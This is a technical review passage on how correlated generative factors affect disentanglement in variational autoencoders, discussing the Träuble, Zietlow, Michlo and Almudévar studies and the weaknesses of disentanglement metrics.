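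A latent axis can be nearly aligned with height and still change foot length substantially. If height has ten times the visual effect of foot length, the tilt at ρ = 0.8 is less than 5 degrees, but the first latent still increases foot length by about 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation of height. The tilt is small because foot length hardly affects the pixels. This is nearly the height-and-remainder code described earlier. Visual effect therefore determines which of the equally likely codes a linear VAE learns. It learns sum and difference when the factors are equally visible, and height and remainder when height is far more visible.

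Reizinger and colleagues' formula puts numbers on this for ρ = 0.8. All the entries are in nats and assume very little noise:

| Code | Loss of likelihood | Penalty, equal visual effect | Penalty, height twice as visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and foot length separately | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Height and remainder | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Sum and difference | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

The disentangled code incurs no penalty for posterior mismatch, because height and foot length affect different pixels. The principal components incur no such penalty either, and they fit the data better. In principle, a mismatch penalty on the entangled codes could outweigh the 0.51 nats that the disentangled code loses under Proposition 1. This can never happen in a linear model with Gaussian factors, where the diagonal posterior only selects among the entangled codes.

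### Turning the axes without any correlation

In the two-pixel example, the factors change different pixels. Real factors change overlapping sets of pixels, which can rotate the latent axes even when the factors are independent. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) showed this by slightly changing the images in dSprites and Shapes3D while keeping the factors the same.

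They first trained a β-VAE many times on the original images and picked out the most disentangled and most entangled runs. On Shapes3D, the entangled runs reliably mixed wall colour and viewing angle in much the same way. In a plane of two latents, colour was the direction from the centre and viewing angle was the distance from it. This suggested that the VAE had a specific second-best set of axes, which a small change might turn into the best.

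Zietlow and colleagues used a separate network to add a faint pattern to each image. They trained it to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled latents and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones. The pattern depended only on the image's factors, and no pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained new models from scratch on the altered images, with ten seeds each. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size instead.

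They scored the models by the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the two latents that have the most mutual information with that factor and divides the difference between them by the factor's entropy. A high average means that each factor has one latent clearly ahead of the rest. On Shapes3D the averages were:

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
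| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The score of permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method that learns from sequences of images, barely changed, so the altered images still contained everything needed to find the factors. Stronger regularisation restored some of the VAEs' performance, but only once they had started to drop latents and could no longer represent every factor.

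The evidence from dSprites is less clear. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on the altered images, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14, probably because the noise obscured factors with little visual effect, such as orientation. The result also depends on the choice of score. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's DCI fell from 0.73 to 0.43 on the altered images and to 0.56 with noise alone. Because the pattern was designed to do damage, the experiment shows how fragile the alignment is but gives little evidence of how often natural images would disturb it.

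### Distances between images

Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, explain the same dependence on pixels through distances between images. Because latent codes are sampled with noise, the decoder sometimes receives a code that belongs to a neighbouring image. The reconstruction loss is then roughly the loss between the two images, usually their mean squared pixel difference. Training reduces this loss by placing similar-looking images next to each other in the latent space.

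In the standard datasets, similar-looking images mostly have similar factors. A large object overlaps more with a slightly smaller one than with a tiny one, so sorting the images by overlap also sorts them by size. The average distance between two images that differ in only one factor also indicates which factors a VAE will learn first. On dSprites, this distance is 0.058 for vertical position, 0.056 for horizontal position, 0.025 for size, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for orientation. As Burgess and colleagues raised their model's information limit, it learned the factors in the same order.

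On Shapes3D the range is wider:

| Factor | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Wall colour | 0.112 |
| Floor colour | 0.109 |
| Object colour | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.021 |
| Size | 0.018 |
| Viewing angle | 0.012 |

Size and viewing angle are the two least visible factors, and their effects are similar in strength. If the linear example applies here, a correlation between them should mix them fairly evenly.

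To test their account, Michlo and colleagues built XYSquares, a dataset in which the order of a factor's values can't be inferred from the distances between images. Each image shows a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide, on a grid of 8 by 8 positions. The dataset has six independent factors and 262,144 images. Since the grid positions don't overlap, moving a square to the next position changes the image exactly as much as moving it across the whole picture. Images that differ only in a square's position along one row are therefore all equally far apart, and such points have no direction of greatest variance. This is the same kind of tie as in the experiment with the square, but in more dimensions.

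People can easily see the factors in these images, but the VAEs did very badly. Michlo and colleagues tried eight values of β and two different numbers of latents, and even their best β-VAE scored far below the best β-VAEs on the standard datasets. So did Ada-GVAE, which gets extra supervision from pairs of images that share some factors.

Two changes improved disentanglement. The first was to move the grid positions closer together, from 8 pixels apart down to 1, so that neighbouring positions overlapped. The number of images and their factors stayed the same, and disentanglement improved as the overlap grew. The second was to add a term to the loss that compares blurred versions of the image and its reconstruction. Blurring makes nearby squares overlap, and it improved the scores of both methods considerably. The second result is stronger evidence that overlap matters, because neither the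 images nor the factors changed.

Michlo and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is "largely accidental" and that researchers have given regularisation too much credit. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far. Simon and colleagues kept the images and the reconstruction loss fixed, and disentanglement still collapsed when they removed the diagonal posterior. The distances between images under the reconstruction loss determine which directions have the most variance, and the diagonal posterior aligns the latents with those directions.

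### How correlation and overlap combine

In a linear model, the latents follow the eigenvectors of the pixels' covariance matrix, A C Aᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix of the factors and the columns of A are the factors' effects on the pixels. These eigenvectors match the factors' effects if the factors are uncorrelated (C is diagonal), their effects don't overlap (the columns of A are perpendicular), and no two factors contribute the same variance to the pixels.

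Correlation between factors and overlap between their visual effects can each entangle the code. If height and foot length are independent but their equally strong visual effects overlap with a cosine of 0.8, the principal components are again the sum and the difference, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. These are the same variances as for a correlation of 0.8 without overlap, so an entangled code does not prove that the factors were correlated in the training data. When correlation and overlap are both 0.8, their effects on the variances multiply, giving 3.24 and 0.04. With a noise variance of 0.1, an ordinary VAE then loses the difference.

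The correlation and the overlap can also offset each other. If one factor brightens the pixels that the other darkens, the overlap is negative, and an overlap of −0.8 cancels a correlation of 0.8. Both variances then become 0.36, so the model has no preferred axes and still doesn't recover the factors.

Deep VAEs may be less sensitive to correlation than linear ones. In a small demonstration, Zietlow and colleagues trained a linear and a nonlinear VAE on a two-dimensional cloud of many small clusters. The linear VAE followed the overall shape of the cloud, and the nonlinear one followed the shape of the individual clusters. Correlation is mainly a property of the overall shape. Even if height and foot length are strongly correlated in the population, a slightly taller person and a person with slightly longer feet can be about equally common close to any one image. A deep VAE that follows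 this local structure could keep the two factors apart at correlations where a linear one would already mix them.

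## What 2,880 unsupervised models did at different correlation strengths

A linear VAE mixes two equally visible factors at any positive correlation, but a deep VAE may hold out for longer. Träuble and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They trained 2,880 deep VAEs without labels, each on images in which they had correlated one pair of factors at a chosen strength or, for comparison, left all factors independent. (The other 1,380 of their 4,260 models learned from pairs of images.)

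### How the researchers correlated the factors

They started from three complete datasets and correlated a different pair of factors in each of five variants:

| Images | Correlated pair | Values of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | object size and viewing angle | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, ∞ |
| dSprites | orientation and horizontal position | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, ∞ |
| MPI3D | the robot arm's two degrees of freedom | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, ∞ |
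| Shapes3D | object colour and object size | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Shapes3D | object colour and viewing angle | 0.2, 0.4 |

The number σ sets the strength of the correlation. The training procedure draws a combination of the two factors c₁ and c₂ with probability

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α is the ratio of the two factors' ranges. If we rescale both factors to run from 0 to 1, α is 1 and the most common combinations lie on the diagonal of a square, where c₁ = c₂. Combinations become rarer with distance from this line, and σ is the width of the band around it. A small σ gives a narrow band and a strong correlation. An infinite σ makes all combinations equally likely, as in the original datasets. The procedure draws all other factors independently and uniformly.

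Since σ is a width, we can't compare it directly with the correlation coefficients in the earlier examples. The following table converts it using the formula. The second column assumes both factors can take any value in their range, and the last three columns use the 8 evenly spaced sizes and 15 evenly spaced viewing angles of Shapes3D.

| σ | Correlation, continuous factors | Correlation, Shapes3D grid | Mutual information, in nats | Largest objects seen from one of the 7 highest angles |
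|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 59% |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47% |

The strongest setting is therefore close to the height and foot length example with ρ = 0.8. By Proposition 1, a disentangled model of these images loses about 0.50 nats per image at σ = 0.2, but only 0.11 at σ = 0.4 and 0.02 at σ = 0.7.

The formula also makes some values of a single factor more common than others. At σ = 0.2, the largest and smallest objects appear 58% as often as medium-sized ones, because part of the band around the line falls outside the square at its corners. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with faces, uneven sampling alone made disentanglement less likely, so it could explain some of the effect in the correlated datasets. A control with the same uneven frequencies but independent factors would have shown whether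 it does. The problem is probably minor, since other pairs of factors hardly became more entangled.

Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models for each of the 16 combinations of dataset and σ in the first table. They used the six methods described earlier, with six settings of each method's penalty and five random seeds per setting. All the models had the same encoder and decoder architecture and ten latents.

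Individual runs vary a lot, so an average over 180 models is much more informative than any one of them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a large study of data with independent factors, found that the choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

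The design covers only pairs of factors that rise together along a straight line, not curved relationships or dependence among three or more factors. Later researchers have made the test harder. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, for example, applies a different kind of method to Shapes3D with up to three correlated pairs at σ = 0.1.

### The pairwise entanglement score

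Shapes3D has six factors, which form 15 pairs. If a model mixes one pair and separates the rest, a score that averages over all factors may barely change, and Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the standard scores. They therefore measured each pair separately, with a procedure adapted from *A Sober Look*:

1. Encode 10,000 images and, for each factor, train decision trees to predict it from the latents. As with the DCI score, read off how much each latent contributes to each prediction. The contributions to one factor add up to 1.
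2. Draw a graph with the factors on one side and the latents on the other. Connect each factor to each latent with a line whose weight is that latent's contribution.
3. Choose a threshold and delete every line with a lower weight. At a high threshold, few lines remain and most factors are separate from each other.
4. Lower the threshold until a path of remaining lines connects the two factors. The threshold at which this happens is the pair's score.

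In the earlier table, latent 1 contributed 0.8 to height and 0.2 to foot length, and latent 2 the reverse. At a threshold of 0.5, height is connected only to latent 1 and foot length only to latent 2. The two factors become connected when the threshold falls to 0.2, so the pair's score is 0.2. The score would be 0 for a perfectly disentangled code, 0.5 if both latents contributed 0.5 to both factors, and 1 if the model had dropped one latent and predicted both factors from a single latent for "size".

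(*A Sober Look* describes factors that merge at a *lower* threshold as more entangled, whereas Träuble and colleagues say the opposite. The procedure supports Träuble and colleagues, because only strong shared connections survive a high threshold.)

One weakness of the score is that the path between two factors can pass through a third. Suppose one latent contributes 0.7 to height and 0.3 to age, and another contributes 0.4 to age and 0.6 to foot length. Height and foot length share no latent, but they still score 0.3 because both are connected to age. The scores of other pairs in the same model are therefore a useful baseline.

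### A large effect on Shapes3D and small ones elsewhere

The table shows the average score of each correlated pair over 180 models, followed by the median score of the other pairs:

| Pair | σ = ∞ | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Other pairs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
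| Other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two degrees of freedom | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Other pairs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | – | – | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Other pairs | – | – | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | – | – | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Other pairs | – | – | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On Shapes3D, the score for the correlated pair, size and viewing angle, rose from 0.08 to 0.38, while the typical score of the other pairs stayed almost the same. The mixing is therefore specific to the correlated pair.

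The correlated pair has a "substantially higher" score than the others on Shapes3D, though Träuble and colleagues write that this is true of all datasets. On dSprites and MPI3D, the difference is only 0.04 even at the strongest correlation. The scores on these two datasets rise with each increase in correlation strength, which is some evidence of a real but small effect.

For dSprites, part of the explanation may be that much of the correlation isn't visible in the images. Squares and ellipses look the same at more than one orientation, and only the third shape, a heart, looks different at every orientation. By Michlo and colleagues' measure, orientation is also less than a third as visible as horizontal position. In the linear example, such a difference keeps the main latent axis close to the more visible factor.

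Even without correlation, the models were also worse at separating the factors of dSprites and MPI3D, where other pairs scored 0.13 and 0.15, compared with 0.08 on Shapes3D. Correlation can't mix latents much further if they are already mixed. Träuble and colleagues also computed the pairwise score from mutual information instead of decision trees. On that score, the two motions of the MPI3D arm reached 0.49 without any correlation, about twice as much as other pairs. This makes sense if both motions move the same object around the picture.

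The mutual information version gives a larger effect on dSprites, where the correlated pair's score rises from 0.14 to 0.34. However, if the images used for scoring are correlated, its score can rise even when the latents are disentangled, so the smaller decision-tree figure is probably more reliable.

On Shapes3D, the models also mixed object colour with size and with viewing angle, with scores of 0.23 to 0.29, so the effect isn't limited to the pair of size and viewing angle. Colour has no natural order, so the "line" in the formula links arbitrary colour numbers to sizes or angles. Träuble and colleagues give no scores for the two colour pairs on independent data. The models trained for size and viewing angle could have provided this baseline, because the three Shapes3D variants become the same dataset when σ is infinite.

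Visual effect may also explain some of the differences between the three Shapes3D pairs. By Michlo and colleagues' distances, size is 1.5 times as visible as viewing angle, object colour is 2.3 times as visible as size, and object colour is 3.5 times as visible as viewing angle. At σ = 0.2 these pairs score 0.38, 0.29 and 0.25 respectively, so factors closer in visibility mix more, as the linear example predicts. But three pairs is a very small sample, and at σ = 0.4 colour and size score slightly higher than size and viewing angle.

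### Weak correlations did little damage

Most of the mixing on Shapes3D appears at σ = 0.4 and 0.2. Going from independent factors to σ = 0.7 accounts for only 0.05 of the total increase of 0.30. Träuble and colleagues conclude that the methods still disentangle weakly correlated factors.

A linear VAE would be more sensitive to correlation than the deep VAEs were. If size were 1.5 times as visible as viewing angle and their visual effects didn't overlap, the correlations of the Shapes3D grid would put the linear VAE's main latent axis about 21 degrees from the direction of size at σ = 0.7, 33 degrees at σ = 0.4 and 38 degrees at σ = 0.2. More than half of this rotation would occur at the weakest correlation (σ = 0.7), where the deep VAEs had barely begun to mix the factors.

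The difference is consistent with Zietlow and colleagues' demonstration, which suggests that a nonlinear VAE follows the local structure of the data. At σ = 0.7 the data cover nearly the whole square of combinations, but at σ = 0.2 they form a narrow band. Most images lie close to the band's edges, so even locally the data extend further along the band than across it. Träuble and colleagues did not test this explanation.

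The loss in likelihood doesn't fully explain the results either. At σ = 0.4, a disentangled code lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.11 nats per image, but the pair's score is already three times as high as without correlation. A model uses many nats to describe each image, so such a small loss seems unlikely to determine the latents by itself. The methods' penalties make the loss larger, and the diagonal posterior favours certain axes however small the difference in likelihood is. Simon and colleagues likewise attribute VAEs' failure on data with dependent structure to the interaction of these two pressures.

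### The methods with the heaviest penalties on dependence

The theory predicted that a heavier penalty on total correlation would help with independent factors and do harm with correlated ones. The scores of individual methods for size and viewing angle on Shapes3D allow a direct comparison:

| Method | σ = ∞ | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
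| β-TCVAE | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| β-VAE | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The order of the methods reversed as the correlation got stronger. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise total correlation directly, separated size and viewing angle best when the two were independent and mixed them most at σ = 0.2. AnnealedVAE was the worst of the four on independent factors and the best at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.7, where the correlation was weak, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE were still ahead, so the penalty still helped on balance.

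The two DIP-VAE variants, which penalise covariance, scored 0.38 and 0.28 at σ = 0.2. None of the six methods avoided the mixing.

This is the clearest sign in the study that the pressure towards independence itself contributes to the problem. It is not conclusive, because each figure averages only 30 models. The penalty settings of different methods also aren't equivalent, which is why *A Sober Look* warns against comparing methods at nominally equal penalties. On dSprites, FactorVAE's score again rose more (from 0.12 to 0.23) than β-VAE's (from 0.12 to 0.18). On MPI3D, both scores rose by about the same amount.

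The pairwise score may also exaggerate the contrast. If a model spreads each factor over many latents, every line in the graph has a low weight, so no pair can score very high. A factor spread evenly over four latents can't score above 0.25 with any other factor. A method that concentrates factors in a few latents will separate them cleanly when it succeeds and score high when it fails, so FactorVAE's steep rise could partly reflect this concentration. Comparing penalty settings within one method would avoid most of these problems, but the published averages combine all six settings.

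### One latent along the line and one across it

Träuble and colleagues used latent traversals to see how factors share latents, because the scores only show that they do. A latent traversal is a row of images that the decoder produces when one latent changes in steps and the others stay fixed.

On Shapes3D with σ = 0.2 or 0.4, the models typically learned two latents that each affected both size and viewing angle. One changed them in the same direction, along the correlation line, and the other changed them in opposite directions, across the line. No latent controlled size alone. At σ = 0.7, neither the latent traversals nor the decision-tree contributions showed this mixing in the model with the best DCI score.

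These latents correspond to the sum and difference in the height example, as the theory of the diagonal posterior predicts for factors with similar visual effects.

A full traversal of the latent across the line often stayed within the range of combinations found in the training images. The sum-and-difference code at ρ = 0.8 shows why. Raising z₁ by 1 changes h + f by 1.90, but raising z₂ by 1 changes h − f by only 0.63. Both latents have a standard deviation of 1, so traversing the usual range of each produces large changes along the line and small ones across it. Every image in the row looks plausible, so someone who checks only for realism will not notice anything wrong.

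The models mixed the pair even though each had ten latents, four more than Shapes3D has factors. The experiment can't show whether the number of latents makes a difference, because it was the same in every model.

### Predictions that depend on the wrong factor

If a program estimates people's height from the latents, and its estimates should not depend on foot length, then height is the target and foot length is the sensitive factor.

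Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, introduced a score for such dependence. They trained decision trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict a target factor from the latents and then computed

unfairness = average over s of TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ|s)).

Here ŷ is the prediction, s is a value of the sensitive factor, and TV is the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Suppose the program predicts "tall" for 50% of all people, for 60% of people with long feet and for 40% of people with short feet. The distance is 0.1 for both groups, so the unfairness is 0.1. The score is zero if the predictions have the same distribution for every value of the sensitive factor, which is called demographic parity.

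Locatello and colleagues applied the score to 12,600 models trained on independent factors. Even with independent factors, the distance reached 15% to 25% on five of seven datasets. The latents mixed the factors, and the trees didn't fully undo the mixing, so the trees' errors depended on the sensitive factor. Models with higher DCI disentanglement scores tended to be less unfair. They left dependent factors for later work.

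Träuble and colleagues took up that case and computed the unfairness for the correlated pair only. On Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, the average unfairness increased with the strength of the correlation. (Their main text describes the score as a kind of mutual information, but the definition in their appendix is the one based on demographic parity.)

This result needs careful interpretation because correlation can violate demographic parity even when the predictions are perfect. In the earlier population where 90% of people with long feet are tall, a perfectly accurate program predicts "tall" for 90% of people with long feet and 50% of people overall. Its unfairness is 0.4, even if it uses only height. Measuring a fault in the latents therefore requires test images without the correlation, which Locatello and colleagues obtained by setting the sensitive factor independently of the others.

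Träuble and colleagues probably did so too. They report that some models trained with paired images on correlated data had an unfairness of zero, which accurate predictions couldn't achieve on correlated test images. If so, the rise in unfairness comes from the mixed latents. A tree splits one latent at a time, so it has to approximate a diagonal boundary across two latents with a series of steps. Near these steps, a change in viewing angle can change the predicted size even if the object stays the same.

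A better predictor could reduce this unfairness without changing the latents. If two latents encode size and viewing angle completely, some function of both will recover size exactly, and its predictions will not depend on viewing angle. Someone who uses a single latent to measure size, or deletes the latent that seems to represent viewing angle, can't remove the dependence this way.

### Images of combinations the models had not seen

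Träuble and colleagues then tested how the models handle combinations that break the correlation. They chose the Shapes3D model whose traversals they had examined at σ = 0.2, because it had separated all the other factors well, so they could concentrate on its two mixed latents. They gave it six images whose combinations of size and viewing angle were practically absent from training, such as a very small object at the largest angle.

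Some combinations of size and angle are practically absent from the training data but not impossible, since the formula gives every combination some probability. With the Shapes3D grid at σ = 0.2, the smallest object at the largest angle should appear about once in 12.5 million training images. If size and angle were independent, it would appear about once in 120.

The model reconstructed all six images with recognisably correct size and viewing angle, so it had not learned that small objects always come with small angles. The researchers also started from one of the unusual images and changed the other latents one at a time. The remaining factors changed as expected, and the two mixed latents still affected size and viewing angle.

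Plotting the values of the two mixed latents for many images showed how this worked. Each point was coloured by the object's size, then by its viewing angle. For the training images, the lines joining points of equal object size and the lines joining points of equal viewing angle ran diagonally across the plot. Extending these lines straight beyond the training images formed a tilted grid, and the unusual images landed close to their expected positions on it.

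In the height example, such images can fall far outside the usual range. A person 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 below in foot length has z₁ = 0 and z₂ ≈ 4.7 in the sum-and-difference code at ρ = 0.8. The prior produces a z₂ at least this high only about once in a million draws, so the model would almost never generate such a person by itself. Given a photograph, the encoder can still output the right value, and the decoder can rebuild the picture if it extrapolates the pattern it learned from ordinary values.

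So the two properties remain distinguishable in the latent space, but its axes don't line up with them. This is a milder failure than losing one of the factors. A transformation of the two latents could realign the grid with the axes, but finding it requires some information about which direction is size and which is viewing angle, and the training images alone don't provide that.

The same pattern appeared in four more Shapes3D models, trained with object colour correlated with either size or viewing angle at σ = 0.2 and 0.4. Colours have no natural order, so their latent values don't have to form a neat sequence, but the models still placed unusual combinations sensibly in the latent space. Each of the five models had the highest DCI score of the 180 trained on the same data. A model that separates the other factors well is also more likely to have a tidy grid for the correlated pair, so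 the pictures show that such extrapolation is possible, but not how common it is.

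## Which measurements detect the mixing

Träuble and colleagues found that the pairwise entanglement score detected the mixing of size and viewing angle, but the standard scores, which cover the whole representation, showed no clear trend as the correlation got stronger. This held both on correlated images, like those used in training, and on images with independent factors. Anyone relying on the standard scores could have concluded that correlation does no harm.

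They then computed the scores for the two correlated factors alone. The DCI disentanglement score now tracked the mixing, but the other scores still showed weak trends or none.

### How a mixed pair can get a good score

Mixing can be hard to see in the DCI score partly because the score is an average over latents. Suppose a model has six latents for the six factors of Shapes3D, where four latents each encode one factor and the other two each encode size and viewing angle equally. DCI measures entropy on a scale where an even split among all six factors counts as 1, so an even split between two factors counts as only 0.39. Subtracting this from 1 gives each mixed latent a score of 0.61, and the average over all six latents is 0.87. If the score is computed for size and viewing angle alone, the same two latents score 0. A drop from 1 to 0.87 is easy to miss because individual models also vary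 in how well they separate the other four factors.

The other scores still have weaknesses when only two factors are left. Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score with β-VAE. To compute it, a researcher picks a factor, such as height, and draws pairs of people of the same height. For each latent, the researcher averages the absolute difference between the two people's codes across the pairs. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared.

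Take the entangled code z₁ = 2h + f and z₂ = h + 2f, where h is height and f is foot length. If the two samples in each pair have the same height, they differ only in foot length, so z₂ differs twice as much as z₁. If they have the same foot length, z₁ differs twice as much as z₂. The classifier can tell the two cases apart by which difference is larger, so the code gets a perfect BetaVAE score. Chen and colleagues criticised the score in 2018 for failing to detect whether latents line up with factors. Träuble and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that any linear transformation of the factors would get a perfect score. If the latents are h + f and h − f, and the two factors vary equally, both cases look the same and the classifier does no better than chance.

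Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to fix this problem. It also holds one factor constant, but records only which latent varies least relative to its usual variance. The code above passes this test too. When height is constant, z₁ keeps a fifth of its usual variance and z₂ keeps four fifths, and the reverse happens when foot length is constant. Each factor therefore has a different least variable latent, even though both latents still vary.

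Like the mutual information gap (MIG), the SAP score of Kumar and colleagues compares a factor's best latent with its second best, but it uses prediction errors instead of mutual information. Neither score penalizes a latent for encoding two factors. Suppose one latent takes a different value for each of the four combinations of height (tall or short) and foot length (long or short), and all other latents are noise. Each factor then has only one informative latent, so the MIG is 1. The DCI disentanglement score is 0, because that latent is equally important for both factors.

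These weaknesses probably don't fully explain the flat trends, because an exact sum-and-difference code would do badly on all four scores if the test images had independent factors of equal variability. The mixing may also have been uneven, or the models may have spread factors over several latents even without correlation.

### The disagreement over 3D faces

Chen and colleagues had been more optimistic, concluding from their synthetic faces that β-TCVAE "has no problem in finding the correct factors of variation" in such a simple dataset, even when the factors are dependent. The faces varied in two angles of the head's pose, with 21 values for one and 11 for the other. They judged the models by MIG, on which β-TCVAE beat both β-VAE and InfoGAN, a generative model without a VAE-style encoder.

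Träuble and colleagues replied that this experiment had not examined the structure of the latents in detail, and that global scores are not enough to diagnose models trained on correlated data. Averaging is a minor problem here, since only two factors varied. Using MIG is a more serious weakness, because in the later study MIG did not track the mixing even for the correlated pair alone.

The two results may not conflict much, because the face factors were only weakly dependent. In Träuble and colleagues' formula, the most common combination is exp(1/(2σ²)) times as likely as the rarest, which gives 2.8 at σ = 0.7, 23 at σ = 0.4 and about 270,000 at σ = 0.2. The ratio of 4 in the face experiment corresponds to σ ≈ 0.6, close to the weakest correlation in the larger study, at which the deep VAEs also kept the two correlated factors mostly separate.

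### Information that a latent inherits

Scores based on mutual information have a deeper problem. As in the height example, even a perfect latent for one factor carries information about any factor correlated with it. Take 100 fruits:

| | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 45 | 5 |
| Strawberries | 5 | 45 |

A latent that encodes only shape inherits information about colour from this population, because nine bananas out of ten are yellow.

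Conditional mutual information measures what is left once the inherited part is gone. It is defined as

I(A; B | C) = H(B | C) − H(B | A, C),

which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B for someone who already knows C. To compute it, one can sort the data into groups with the same value of C, measure the mutual information of A and B inside each group, and average over the groups according to their size. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* gives the example of Nobel prizes and chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person, but much of this dependence disappears among equally wealthy countries.

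In the fruit example, the condition is shape, the factor that the latent is supposed to encode. The shape latent has the same value for every banana, so it can't distinguish yellow bananas from red ones. The same is true among strawberries. The conditional mutual information between the shape latent and colour, given shape, is therefore exactly zero.

A mixed code behaves differently. Let the first latent be 1 for yellow bananas, −1 for red strawberries and 0 for the two unusual combinations, so that it encodes how typical a banana or strawberry the fruit is. Let the second latent be 1 for red bananas, −1 for yellow strawberries and 0 for all the ordinary fruit. These are the sum and difference codes for fruit, and together they identify every combination. The table gives the information in each latent, in bits:

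| Latent | Shape | Colour | Colour, given shape | Shape, given colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Colour only | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Each separate latent has a zero in one of the last two columns, and no mixed latent does. The last row also shows that conditioning can increase mutual information. The difference latent alone gives little information about colour, because it is 0 for most fruit. But once we know that a fruit is a banana, we can use the latent to tell whether it is yellow or red.

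### Minimal and sufficient latents

Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, build a definition of disentanglement on this idea. They start from three properties that other researchers had described for independent factors, and restate them with conditional mutual information:

- A latent is modular if it carries no information about the other factors once its own factor is known.
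- It is compact if the other latents add no information about its factor once this latent is known.
- The whole code is explicit if the image adds no information about a factor once all the latents are known.

They then reduce these to two stronger properties, sufficiency and minimality. A latent z is sufficient for a factor y if it contains everything the image x reveals about y. They prove that this is equivalent to z being compact in a code that is explicit about y. A latent is minimal if it contains only information about y. Minimality implies modularity, and it also excludes nuisances, which are anything in the image other than the chosen factors, such as a fruit's shadow. A modular latent for shape could still vary with the shadow.

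Real latents are rarely perfect, so the 2026 revision of the paper turns both properties into scores between 0 and 1:

minimality = I(z; y) / I(z; x), sufficiency = I(z; y) / I(y; x).

Minimality is the share of the latent's content that concerns the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor that the latent captures. To score a whole code, Almudévar and colleagues average minimality over the latents, using the best-matching factor for each, and average sufficiency over the factors, using the best-matching latent for each.

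The scores are estimated by sorting each latent's values into bins and counting how often each bin occurs with each labelled value of a factor. These counts give I(z; y). The encoder always gives the same code to the same image, so I(z; x) is the entropy of the binned latent. If the image fully determines the factor, I(y; x) is the factor's entropy. For the sum latent and shape in the fruit example, I(z; y) is 0.90 bits, I(z; x) is 1.37 bits and I(y; x) is 1 bit, so minimality is 0.90/1.37 = 0.66 and sufficiency is 0.90/1 = 0.90.

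The following table compares the separate and mixed codes on the original 100 fruits and on a balanced set with 25 of each combination:

| Score | Separate, 100 fruits | Mixed, 100 fruits | Separate, balanced | Mixed, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimality | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 |

On the correlated fruit, the mixed code wrongly gets a higher MIG score than the separate code. The separate code scores lower because its colour latent also predicts shape well, second only to its shape latent, while the mixed code has one latent that predicts both factors well and another that predicts neither. The separate code gets full marks for minimality and sufficiency on both sets.

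However, the same mixed code scores 0.90 for sufficiency on the correlated fruit and 0.50 on the balanced fruit. Almudévar and colleagues consider this kind of increase desirable, because a latent that mixes shape with colour contains more information about shape when the two are correlated. But it makes the scores hard to compare across correlation strengths. If each model were tested on images like those it was trained on, sufficiency could rise while the latents became more mixed.

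### How the new scores performed

The 2024 version of the paper estimated minimality with regression models instead of bins and tested it on hand-constructed latents. Of the three factors, the third was either independent of the other two or equal to their average. Latents that each depended on one factor had a minimality of 0.99 in both cases. A latent that depended on the average of the first two factors scored 0.33 when all three were independent and 0.99 when the third factor was that average. Like any score based on labels, minimality therefore depends on which quantities the researcher chooses as factors.

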